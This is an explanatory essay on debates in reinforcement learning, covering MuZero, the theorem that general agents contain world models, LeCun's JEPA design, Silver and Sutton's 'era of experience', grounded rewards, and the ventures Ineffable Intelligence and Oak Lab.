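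MuZero uses one network to turn what it observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and reward. A third estimates from each hidden state how good the position is and which moves are promising. The agent uses these networks to search through possible futures before it acts. During training, it plays out five hypothetical steps from a recorded position and compares its estimates with the rewards that actually followed, the returns, and the moves its own search preferred. It never has to predict what the board or screen will look like.

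MuZero's model learns only from numbers derived from reward, and that was enough to match AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, slightly above the 1,920% of the best earlier agent, which had no model. MuZero scored higher than that agent in 42 of the games. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with a standard model-free one in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So a model can help even when everything it learns from derives from reward.

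MuZero still used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, about ten years of continuous play. When Hafner and colleagues compared agents on a budget of 200 million frames, DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. This is one comparison between two complicated systems, but the result is what we would expect from the information argument.

MuZero's model also captures only what its task requires. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for some set of policies, even if it is wrong about everything else, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero as learning a model of this kind. Suppose a game shows a clock that has no effect on the score. MuZero can leave the clock out of its model, so it has less to learn. But if the designers later reward it for acting on the hour, it has to learn about the clock from scratch, whereas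 a model trained to predict the whole screen would already predict how the hands move.

The same weakness can appear even when the reward stays the same. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model is poor at evaluating policies it hasn't seen, which limits how much the agent can improve by planning. MuZero's search reduces this problem by concentrating on moves the agent already rates as promising, where the model is more accurate.

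A more varied task would leave fewer such gaps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the more policies and value functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify, and in the limit only the true dynamics remain. This gives Silver and colleagues a good answer to the clock example, because they have in mind an agent with a long and varied life, in which the clock would probably matter eventually.

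### Whether general agents must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, however it was trained.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the odds of each transition never change. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as "get to the kitchen, then immediately turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It must also be deterministic, always taking the same action given the same history and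 goal.

The proof shows how to recover the probability of any transition by watching which goals the agent chooses. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. We offer the agent two goals, and its first action commits it to one of them. Either way, it then pushes the door ten times. It achieves the first goal if the door opens more than r times, and the second if the door opens at most r times. We then repeat the offer with higher values of r.

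If the door opens 70% of the time, it has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times out of 10, so at r = 6 the best agent still chooses the first goal. At r = 7 it switches to the second, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times. We can infer from the switch at 7 that the door opens about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, we can build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

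An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the sticky door, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 yields an estimate within about 0.07 of the true value at depth 100 and within about 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate yields an estimate within about 0.065 at depth 1,000. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to have long-range competence, even if it usually fails.

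Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the estimate of an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 1,000 can be off by about 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. The agent may therefore not have learned that the event can happen at all, which might matter a great deal if the event is a fatal accident.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model. To act well, they have to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover those probabilities from the agents' behaviour. The team also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle goals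 with more steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the restrictive assumption that the agent sees everything. The new proof also covers agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. A further result, for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, so it requires much less of the agent.

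But Cifuentes also explains why the extension is odd. The goals are about the true state of the world, so an agent that can't see that state may achieve a goal without knowing it. After the first choice, the best policy in the proof moves mostly at random until it reaches the right place. This works because there is no penalty for taking a long time. With a time penalty, the result might be false. And if the goals were only about what the agent can observe, the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

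The goals in the original proof are also peculiar. Hardly anyone wants a robot that can push a door 100 times and have it open at most 63 times. An agent could be very good at cooking, driving and office work but bad at goals like this, and the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small set of goals, which makes its conditions easier to meet, and they expect that other sets would work too. They also say that the policy encodes a model without necessarily using it to plan.

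Each side can find some support in the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, so researchers may as well build world models explicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem in arguing that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on policies. The project trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, and either uses it as a separate simulator or combines it with the agent.

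But the theorem also partly supports Silver and colleagues. An agent that becomes good at enough goals acquires a world model even if nobody trained it to predict anything, and they think abilities in general arise this way. However, the theorem assumes an agent that can pursue many goals on request, while their agent has only one reward. A pebble collector with a long life would face many subgoals, but the proof doesn't guarantee that these would be varied enough for the theorem to apply.

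The theorem doesn't settle how an agent should get its model, so the information argument is still relevant. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and just listing the most likely next state for each takes about 430 bits. An agent could collect this information by watching a few hundred transitions. If it learned only from pass-or-fail results, which give at most one bit each, it would need at least 430 attempts, and probably far more.

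### LeCun's alternative

People use "world model" to mean many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. LeCun wants a predictor that an agent can plan with, and thinks that generating realistic video is the wrong way to get one.

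The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes learning this predictor with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns the present scene into a representation, and another does the same for a later scene. The predictor is trained to predict the second representation from the first. Because training measures the error between representations instead of pixels, the networks can ignore unpredictable details. For example, a car's model can represent where the other cars are going and leave out the ripples in a puddle.

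If both networks turn every scene into the same representation, the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing. Engineers prevent this failure, called collapse, by adding terms to the training objective that force different scenes to have different representations, or by limiting which networks a given error can change.

The rest of the agent uses the predictor to decide what to do:

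1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states with a single number, which measures the agent's discomfort.
5. The actor changes its proposal to reduce the cost, and repeats this until it finds a good plan.
6. The agent carries out the beginning of the plan and observes the result.

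Another module, the configurator, sets up the others for the current task. In familiar situations, the agent can also act directly on what it perceives, without planning.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of its built-in constraints. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Its training examples come from a short-term memory, which stores states together with the costs the agent incurred in them. The critic lets the agent account for distant consequences while planning only a few steps ahead.

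Parts of this design now exist. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a Meta team that included LeCun, trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to teach it how actions change a scene. With the resulting model, robot arms in two laboratories could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, although the model had received no reward and no training data from those laboratories. The system planned by choosing the actions whose predicted results were closest to a picture of the desired result. For longer tasks, people also had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages.

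LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to develop these ideas, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. That view is hard to reconcile with their current abilities in mathematics and programming, but his case is stronger for robots, which have to deal with things people seldom write down. The recent evidence for his approach is mixed. Tech Times reports that in late May 2026 researchers close to him released a mathematical argument in favour of what JEPA models learn to predict, along with results showing that current models are still brittle. Nobody has yet published an agent that combines all of his modules and learns a wide range of skills.

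### Whether the cost module is reward under another name

Meta AI describes an agent whose ultimate goal is to minimize its intrinsic cost over the long run. Formally, this is very nearly the standard goal of reinforcement learning, because minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a reward equal to minus that cost. The agent's critic predicts future costs, so it is a value function with the sign reversed.

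In reinforcement learning, the agent usually doesn't know how the environment computes its reward, so it has to act and see what it gets. LeCun's agent has the intrinsic cost built in, so it can compute the cost of a state it has only imagined. If the cost formula is suitable, the agent can also work out which small change to a plan would lower the cost. These abilities make planning much more efficient, but somebody first has to write a formula that detects damage or discomfort in the agent's own representation of the world. Sutton and Barto's convention would still place the formula in the environment, because the agent can't change it.

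The other difference is that the cost can vary with the task. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, both parts of the cost module contain several submodules, each of which gives the agent a particular drive. The cost is a weighted sum of their outputs, and the configurator sets the weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times, much as a person who is both hungry and tired deals with one problem and then the other. If the weights can change without constraint, it is unclear what the agent minimizes over its lifetime. But if the configurator sets them to keep the long-run intrinsic cost low, the agent still has a single objective, and changing the weights is a means to it.

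Whether hard-wired costs would keep such an agent safe is a separate matter, and LeCun's critics doubt it.

### One objective, several learning signals

The two camps are therefore much closer on what an agent should pursue than on how it should learn:

| System | The number it tries to improve | What mainly shapes its picture of the world |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Return | Rewards, values and the results of its own search |
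| DreamerV3 | Return | Reconstructing and predicting observations |
| LeCun's proposed agent | Long-run intrinsic cost | Predicting representations |
| Robot arms with V-JEPA 2 | Distance from a goal picture | Predicting representations |

Every system in the table tries to improve one number. If "reward is enough" means only that an agent's sole objective can be one number, LeCun's design is compatible with the claim, and Silver and colleagues could describe his agent as a reward maximizer that happens to learn efficiently. LeCun could accept that description and still find it uninteresting, because he thinks the hard part of building the agent is teaching it everything it doesn't learn from that number.

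LeCun and Silver and colleagues disagree about the learning signal. LeCun wants the agent to learn to predict the world first, mostly by watching, with reward playing a very small part. Silver and colleagues don't require reward to be the only learning signal, but they expect the agent's pursuit of reward to determine what else it learns. MuZero shows that an agent can learn a great deal from signals derived from reward, at least in games that produce rewards quickly and let the agent play for years. Dreamer's ablation and the small number of bits in each reward suggest that this is an inefficient way to learn about a complicated scene. An agent in the physical world can't practice for ten years before it becomes useful, so LeCun seems to have the stronger argument there.

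His approach has its own difficulty, though, because a JEPA learns to ignore what it can't predict, even when it matters. The ball in a video game may occupy only a few pixels and bounce unpredictably, so a model could leave it out and still predict the rest of the screen very well. Reward would quickly teach an agent that the ball is important. An agent in a world too big to model completely needs some such guide to what is worth predicting, and prediction error alone doesn't provide one.

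## The proposal that agents learn mainly from their own experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents meant to become better at medicine or engineering than anyone alive will learn mainly from experience. Experience here means data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Such agents can't rely on text that people have already written, as language models did, or on unlimited attempts at a game, as MuZero and DreamerV3 did. The paper is a preprint of a book chapter and offers a history of the field, a forecast and a research programme, but no new experiments.

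### From simulation to human data to experience

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning agents mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II, learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, and managed data centre cooling. Each problem had clear boundaries and a single, precisely defined reward. The agents never progressed to open-ended problems, which have many goals, most of them hard to define.

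In the era of human data, language models gained the breadth that earlier reinforcement learning agents lacked, because human text contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. But engineers also stopped using many reinforcement learning methods. When people rate a model's answers, their judgement replaces a learned value function. A model that starts out knowing a great deal has less need to explore, and one that reasons in human terms has less need for a world model. According to Silver and Sutton, agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero had done when it found new strategies in chess and Go. They expect agents in the era of experience to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

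They give two reasons for the change. First, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong agent has run out or soon will. Sutton made the same argument at a Shanghai conference that September, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Second, human data limits what agents can learn, because it can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

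The second argument is incomplete, because human data may lack a theorem and still contain every idea needed to prove it. A language model that proves a new theorem after a lot of reinforcement learning isn't a counterexample, though, since the claim is about human data used alone.

Laboratories can also make synthetic data, usually by having a model write new training examples. Silver and Sutton reply that an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for doing this, whereas experience gets harder as the agent gets better, as an opponent does in self-play. Javed objects to synthetic data, as he does to simulators, because it depends on human experts. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he asks who would generate it if all the engineers at the big labs went on vacation. He is right that this is a bottleneck, but it shrinks as AI systems take over more of the engineers' work.

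### Streams, actions and thoughts

The forecast comes down to four changes, and Silver and Sutton illustrate them with three imaginary assistants, for health, education and science.

The agents would learn from long streams of experience instead of short episodes. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. The health assistant would track a user's sleep, activity and eating habits through wearable devices for months and adjust its advice based on the results. The education assistant would spend months or years teaching someone a language, and the science assistant might spend as long trying to find a new material. Over such long periods, a step that looks bad in the short term can be worth taking, such as a difficult lesson that leaves the student discouraged for a day.

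One person's stream doesn't contain much information, though. Suppose a user's resting heart rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, and an earlier bedtime would lower it by 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the assistant would need about 140 days with each bedtime, or more than nine months in total. It could learn much faster by pooling data from thousands of users, but then it would be learning mostly from other people's experience.

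The agents would also act in the world, whereas the chatbots of the time mainly exchanged text with a user. Animals communicate with the same muscles and senses they use for everything else. Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate a computer through the screen as people do, and to write code and call other programs directly when that works better. Through such interfaces the science assistant could read environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. Action alone doesn't bring about the era of experience, however, because a language model can run programs and receive their error messages without the model itself changing.

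The fourth change concerns reasoning. Language models reason by writing out steps in human language, and Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that this is the best medium for thought. An agent might discover something more efficient, perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities that people couldn't read. They add that an agent trained on human thinking inherits its mistakes. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, so the agent has to do the same.

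The historical argument supports testing ideas against the world, but it gives little support to non-human thought, because human scientists made all of those transitions while thinking in human languages and mathematics. An agent could just as well reason in plain English and check its conclusions in a laboratory. Under the proposal, the agent would do this checking with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and correct the model when the predictions were wrong.

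### How this differs from the 2021 hypothesis

The reward-is-enough hypothesis explains why abilities exist, while the 2025 paper predicts how engineers will obtain them. Either could be right even if the other is wrong. For example, a vast new supply of useful human data might delay or prevent the era of experience, but it would not affect whether reward explains why squirrels remember where they buried their nuts.

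Silver and Sutton forecast that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves plenty of room for people. Agents can still start from human data, as their example AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, did with about a hundred thousand human proofs. They also say that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people. People already had a role in the 2021 paper's kitchen robot example, where the reward could come from a person who checked the cleaning.

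Silver and Sutton's main concession is that an agent pursuing one fixed reward doesn't look like a general assistant that people can steer. They mention the 2021 paper's suggestion that even a reward for collecting pebbles might be enough to produce general intelligence, and they don't withdraw it. But one user may want to get fit and another to pass a Spanish exam, so they propose a reward that changes with the user's goal.

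This doesn't strictly contradict the older hypothesis, because an agent that collects pebbles could be highly intelligent but useless to people. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If an assistant with thousands of different users and goals became generally intelligent, that might be due in large part to the variety people supplied, as with AdA's tasks in XLand.

### What makes a reward grounded

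A grounded reward comes from the measured consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton contrast it with human prejudgement, where an expert rates what the agent proposes before anyone has seen the result. A pastry chef who scores a recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake. If someone eats the cake and reports that it tasted good, that report is a grounded reward. A reward is grounded when it is based on a consequence that has already occurred, whether a person or an instrument supplies it.

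An agent that learns from an expert's judgment of its ideas is limited by what the expert recognizes as good. A chef who is sure that soy sauce ruins a chocolate cake will give the recipe a low score, and an agent that learns from the chef's scores will stop suggesting it. An agent that learns from the reactions of people who eat the cake can find out that the chef was wrong.

Silver and Sutton say the world is full of grounded signals and list about two dozen, including hunger, profit, exam results, likes and energy consumption. Some fit the definition better than others:

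| Signal | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A chef's score for a recipe | The chef's expectation | How the cake tastes |
| A report from someone who ate the cake | How it tasted to that person | Whether the next person will like it |
| A Spanish exam result | The student's answers on one day | Whether the student can hold a conversation |
| Profit | Income minus costs | Costs that fall on outsiders |
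| Likes | Readers' reactions to a post | Whether the post was true or useful |

An exam result is a consequence of the teaching, but people decided beforehand which Spanish to test, and an examiner who marks an essay judges it much as the chef judged the recipe. The exam also fits the argument about ceilings poorly, because a student can't score above full marks, and an assistant that discovers a much better way to teach conversation gets no credit for it if the exam is written. A software test suite is similarly mixed, since the computer runs the program but a person decided in advance what the program should do.

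Profit is a better example of a grounded reward. It depends on accounting conventions, but no expert has to approve the strategy that produced it, and a business can profit from a strategy that every consultant would have advised against. However, profit measures something narrower than most people want from a business, and it is still a grounded reward when a factory increases it by polluting a river.

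Likes are the hardest case. If the agent's goal is to please readers, a like is a grounded signal because it is a consequence of what the agent did. But if the goal is to give good medical advice, a reader who likes the post hasn't tried the advice yet and is prejudging it, as an expert rater does, with less knowledge.

So whether a signal is grounded seems to depend on the goal, and to be a matter of degree. The line between eating a cake and reading a recipe is clear because the goal is simple. For learning Spanish or getting healthy, people have to choose which consequences to measure, and this brings back some of the prejudgement that the grounded reward was supposed to remove. The grounded reward still removes quite a lot of it. An exam board judges what students should know, but not each of the assistant's lessons, so the assistant can still discover better ones.

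Prejudgement also has the advantage of coming before the action is taken. A doctor can reject a dangerous diet before the patient tries it, and a good materials scientist can rule out a hopeless experiment in a minute instead of waiting a month for the result. An agent that had to learn everything from grounded rewards would take longer and make more mistakes, so in practice an agent would probably do best to use both prejudgement and grounded rewards.

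### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build a "superlearner" without using human data. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). Its investors include the British Business Bank and Sovereign AI, a British government fund that offers its companies access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). Ineffable Intelligence has since arranged to use Google Cloud's hardware too, as Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

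In September six people joined Ineffable with the title of cofounder. Kahn reports that four came from Google DeepMind, and that three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that reached the top level of human play in StarCraft II. One of those three, Junhyuk Oh, now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable. The two cofounders from outside DeepMind are Alexandre Laterre, formerly head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham, who was a partner at one of Ineffable's first investors.

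The company's plan is stricter about human data than the forecast it comes from. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the April round, describe a system that discovers everything for itself, from elementary motor skills to new branches of mathematics, with "no human data to shortcut the system". The assistants in the 2025 paper could start from human data, and they work among people and use people's reports as rewards. A superlearner trained without human text can't begin as a health assistant. In this respect the plan is closer to the 2021 hypothesis, and its success would be much better evidence for that hypothesis than a good health assistant would be.

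It also has to solve problems that the assistants could avoid. NVIDIA says the system may need new kinds of model and new training algorithms. The superlearner is still a plan, and the company's announcements up to September 2026 cover money, staff and computing power without specifying the reward or the environment.

### An algorithm found by experience

Oh's best-known recent work bears on whether machines could find those new algorithms themselves. People designed nearly all the learning rules in use, including temporal-difference learning, but in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, including Silver, had a machine search for a rule.

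Each agent in the system outputs a policy and some additional predictions, several of which have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's predictions, actions and rewards as input and produces targets towards which the agent adjusts its policy and predictions. The meta-network therefore serves as the learning rule. Many agents learn by this rule in many environments at once, and the system adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents' learning earn them more reward. The designers do not specify that the initially meaningless predictions should estimate future reward, and the meta-network's training determines what they come to represent.

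The resulting rule beat all existing rules on the Atari games, a standard set of tests. It also did better than several leading human-designed algorithms on difficult tests that had played no part in its discovery, so its advantage was not limited to Atari. A second rule, discovered using a larger and more varied collection of environments, generalized even better.

This work is probably the strongest published support for the idea that experience can replace human design, since it applies the idea to the design of the learner. But people still chose the environments, built the networks and set the general form of the rule. They also kept some predictions with conventional meanings, such as the value of an action. All the environments were simulated and had ready-made rewards, which places the work in what Silver and Sutton call the era of simulation. It is unknown whether a rule found in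 games would suit a health assistant that gets one noisy reading a day.

### Oak Lab and continual learning

Sutton has taken a smaller and more theoretical route. In July 2026 he and Javed left Keen Technologies, a company founded by the games programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026). In November, Javed announced an investment of undisclosed size led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners (*Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, 2026). Fortune (2026) names Adaption Labs and Core Automation among other new companies pursuing continual learning.

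Javed told Sequoia Capital that the eventual target is a mind with a trillion parameters running on 20 watts, which is impossible with today's memory chips. Sutton replied that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so for now they only need to run it on 2,000 watts. His arithmetic is right, but over five years the improvement would be only tenfold. The 20-watt agent therefore depends on the chip industry as well as on better algorithms.

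Continual learning means that an agent never stops learning from what happens to it. Sutton thinks the adjective is silly, because all natural learning is continual. He criticizes language models because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once people start using the models. A chatbot can take account of new information from a user during a conversation, but Javed describes this as a change in the model's state, not in the model. In the 2025 paper, however, adaptation within a conversation counts as a form of learning from experience.

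Javed does not object to pretraining, as long as learning continues afterwards. He accepts that some products already do this to a degree. The coding tool Cursor, for example, updates its autocomplete model from the behaviour of many users, but he says a user who wants to teach it something specific has to compete with 100,000 others.

If engineers simply updated a large network after every new example, the network would lose much of what it had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Sutton regards it as "totally curable". Part of the cure is to give every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. If a new example produces the same error signal for two weights, one with a step size of 0.0001 and the other 0.1, the first moves a thousandth as far, so whatever it stores barely changes.

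It is hard to know which weights to protect. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. Their brains have to overwrite something that had been true for twenty years, which a permanently tiny step size would prevent. Oak Lab's answer is to have the network learn the step sizes too, and to keep adjusting them. As a result, Javed doesn't think the method could be added to an existing language model, so using it would mean training a new one from the beginning.

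The other part of the solution is a supply of new features. A network starts with random weights, and training gradually uses up that variety. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this problem by training networks on a long series of tasks, such as telling two kinds of picture apart and then two others. Ordinary networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a very shallow network. The team's method, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values, and networks that used it kept learning.

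That result concerns a network losing its ability to learn. A network that keeps this ability could still suffer badly from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of what it has already learned. The published work thus supports one half of the solution, and Sutton says they hope to put the two halves together "in the next couple years".

### The OaK design

Continual learning is meant to support a larger design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which Sutton presented in August 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as an agent that learns a world model, never stops learning in any of its parts, gives each weight its own learned step size and keeps inventing new abstractions. The steps for inventing them, as MIT CSAIL lists them, can be illustrated with a household robot:

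1. The robot creates a new feature, such as "the dishwasher is empty".
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way to do so, including when to stop. Researchers call this an option.
4. It learns to predict the outcome, such as an empty machine and full cupboards ten minutes later.
5. It plans with these predictions, treating "empty the dishwasher" as a single step.

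The last step makes the others worthwhile. A robot that plans in individual muscle movements would need thousands of them to make breakfast, but one that has learned a few dozen options might need only five or six. In effect, the robot gives itself small rewards for reaching its own subgoals, and these provide far more feedback than the main reward does. OaK therefore fits the version of reward-is-enough in which the main reward is the only objective but not the only learning signal.

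The weak point is the first step, inventing features, because the number of possible features is unlimited and nearly all of them are useless. Javed gives the example of athletes, who invent odd private terms for very specific movements. Nobody knows how to get a machine to do the equivalent. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton went further and said the field had no examples of systems that learn a model and then plan with it, but MuZero does this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. This version is more defensible, because MuZero learns its own hidden states but still plans one move at a time.

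This list of unsolved problems is more demanding than the 2025 paper suggested. Silver and Sutton believed that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for the era of experience. A year later Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "suitable algorithms" includes ideas nobody has had yet, but that makes the original forecast much weaker. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones before they perform better, and says this is why large companies won't pursue them. He may be right, but his prediction means outsiders could learn very little from poor early results at Oak Lab.

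## Whether intelligence needs imitation of humans

Ineffable Intelligence plans to train its agent without human data, while nearly every other leading AI company first trains a network to predict human text. There are three common views of what that text contributes. The first is that it saves time, but a good enough learner could do without it. The second is that it limits the system, because a system that copies people can't get much better than they are. The third is that it is necessary in practice, because a machine would take too long to discover everything for itself.

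These views are more compatible than they seem in the debate. A system might learn Go faster from human games without needing them, yet be unable to learn medicine without human text. It might also need human data to get started but stay near human level if it learned from nothing else.

### Sutton and Karpathy on where learning starts

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models start in the wrong place because they have no goal. Patel offered the usual defence that pretraining gives a model a prior, a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem, so the model gets some answers right and reward can improve on them. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a belief about something that can turn out true or false. An agent with a reward can test what people told it, because the right action is the one that brings more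 reward. Sutton argued that a system that only predicts text has no such test and therefore no prior knowledge.

This is a fair criticism of pretraining by itself, but it mostly stops applying once engineers add a reward. If a correct proof earns a reward of 1, the model's first attempts are testable guesses about how to earn it. Sutton accepted that mathematical problems can give a model a goal, but he said mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

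Sutton's other argument is historical. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He guesses that this is because researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach and lose to people using methods that scale. If he is right, the problem is researchers' habits, and a laboratory could avoid it by using most of its computing power for learning from experience after pretraining.

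In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't lead civilization to a dead end. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. He also described imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, though text shows the model the right token and a reward doesn't.

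In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) agreed with much of Sutton's criticism. He accepted that language models train on a finite supply of human text, that people select the examples for later training, and that engineers tune the reinforcement learning environments. He also agreed that animals don't learn by supervised learning, since an animal may watch a demonstration but nobody gives it the muscle commands. But he denied that animals start from nothing. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. If it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning agent does, it "wouldn't get very far at all".

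Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation, and that the rest adjusts something powerful that evolution had already built. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the resulting models as ghosts rather than animals, meaning that they are imperfect replicas of humanity's documents.

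In *Andrej Karpathy* that October, Patel objected that DNA can't store the finished settings of a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, and a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, which leaves one bit for every 17,000 connections. Patel argued that evolution must therefore supply mostly a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and becomes able to learn from whatever input it is given. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks models rely on too heavily, and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

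That reply brings him closer to Sutton. If the valuable product is an ability to learn, human text is one way to produce it, and there may be others. AdA, the XLand agent, used no human text and learned to work out new tasks within a few attempts, though only tasks of the kind its designers had built. Evolution produced intelligence without any intelligent beings to copy, so imitation can't be necessary in principle.

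The case for practical necessity is that learning without imitation takes too much trial and error. Karpathy told Patel about an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Agents that pressed keys and clicked at random earned too few rewards to learn anything. Engineers now train agents for the same job by starting from a language model. The early agents had the same exploration problem as the agent in the building with twelve rooms, and human text is the most general solution anyone has found.

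### What people learn from one another

Sutton also denies that imitation matters much in people. He says infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. "Squirrels don't go to school," he told Patel, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel answered with a theory from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live in the Arctic, people have to make bait, find seals, kill them and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes a small improvement. If a process has twenty steps and each generation can discover one, people who copy will know all twenty after twenty generations, instead of never getting past the first.

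Other animals mostly don't copy one another. Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. On his account, humans pulled ahead so quickly largely because they began to pass on what they learned, not because each brain suddenly became much better at learning.

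Sutton accepts Henrich's theory but calls imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. Whether it is small depends on what one wants to explain. Squirrels may well share most of the machinery people use to learn, but they don't make semiconductors, and a person who grew up without other people wouldn't either.

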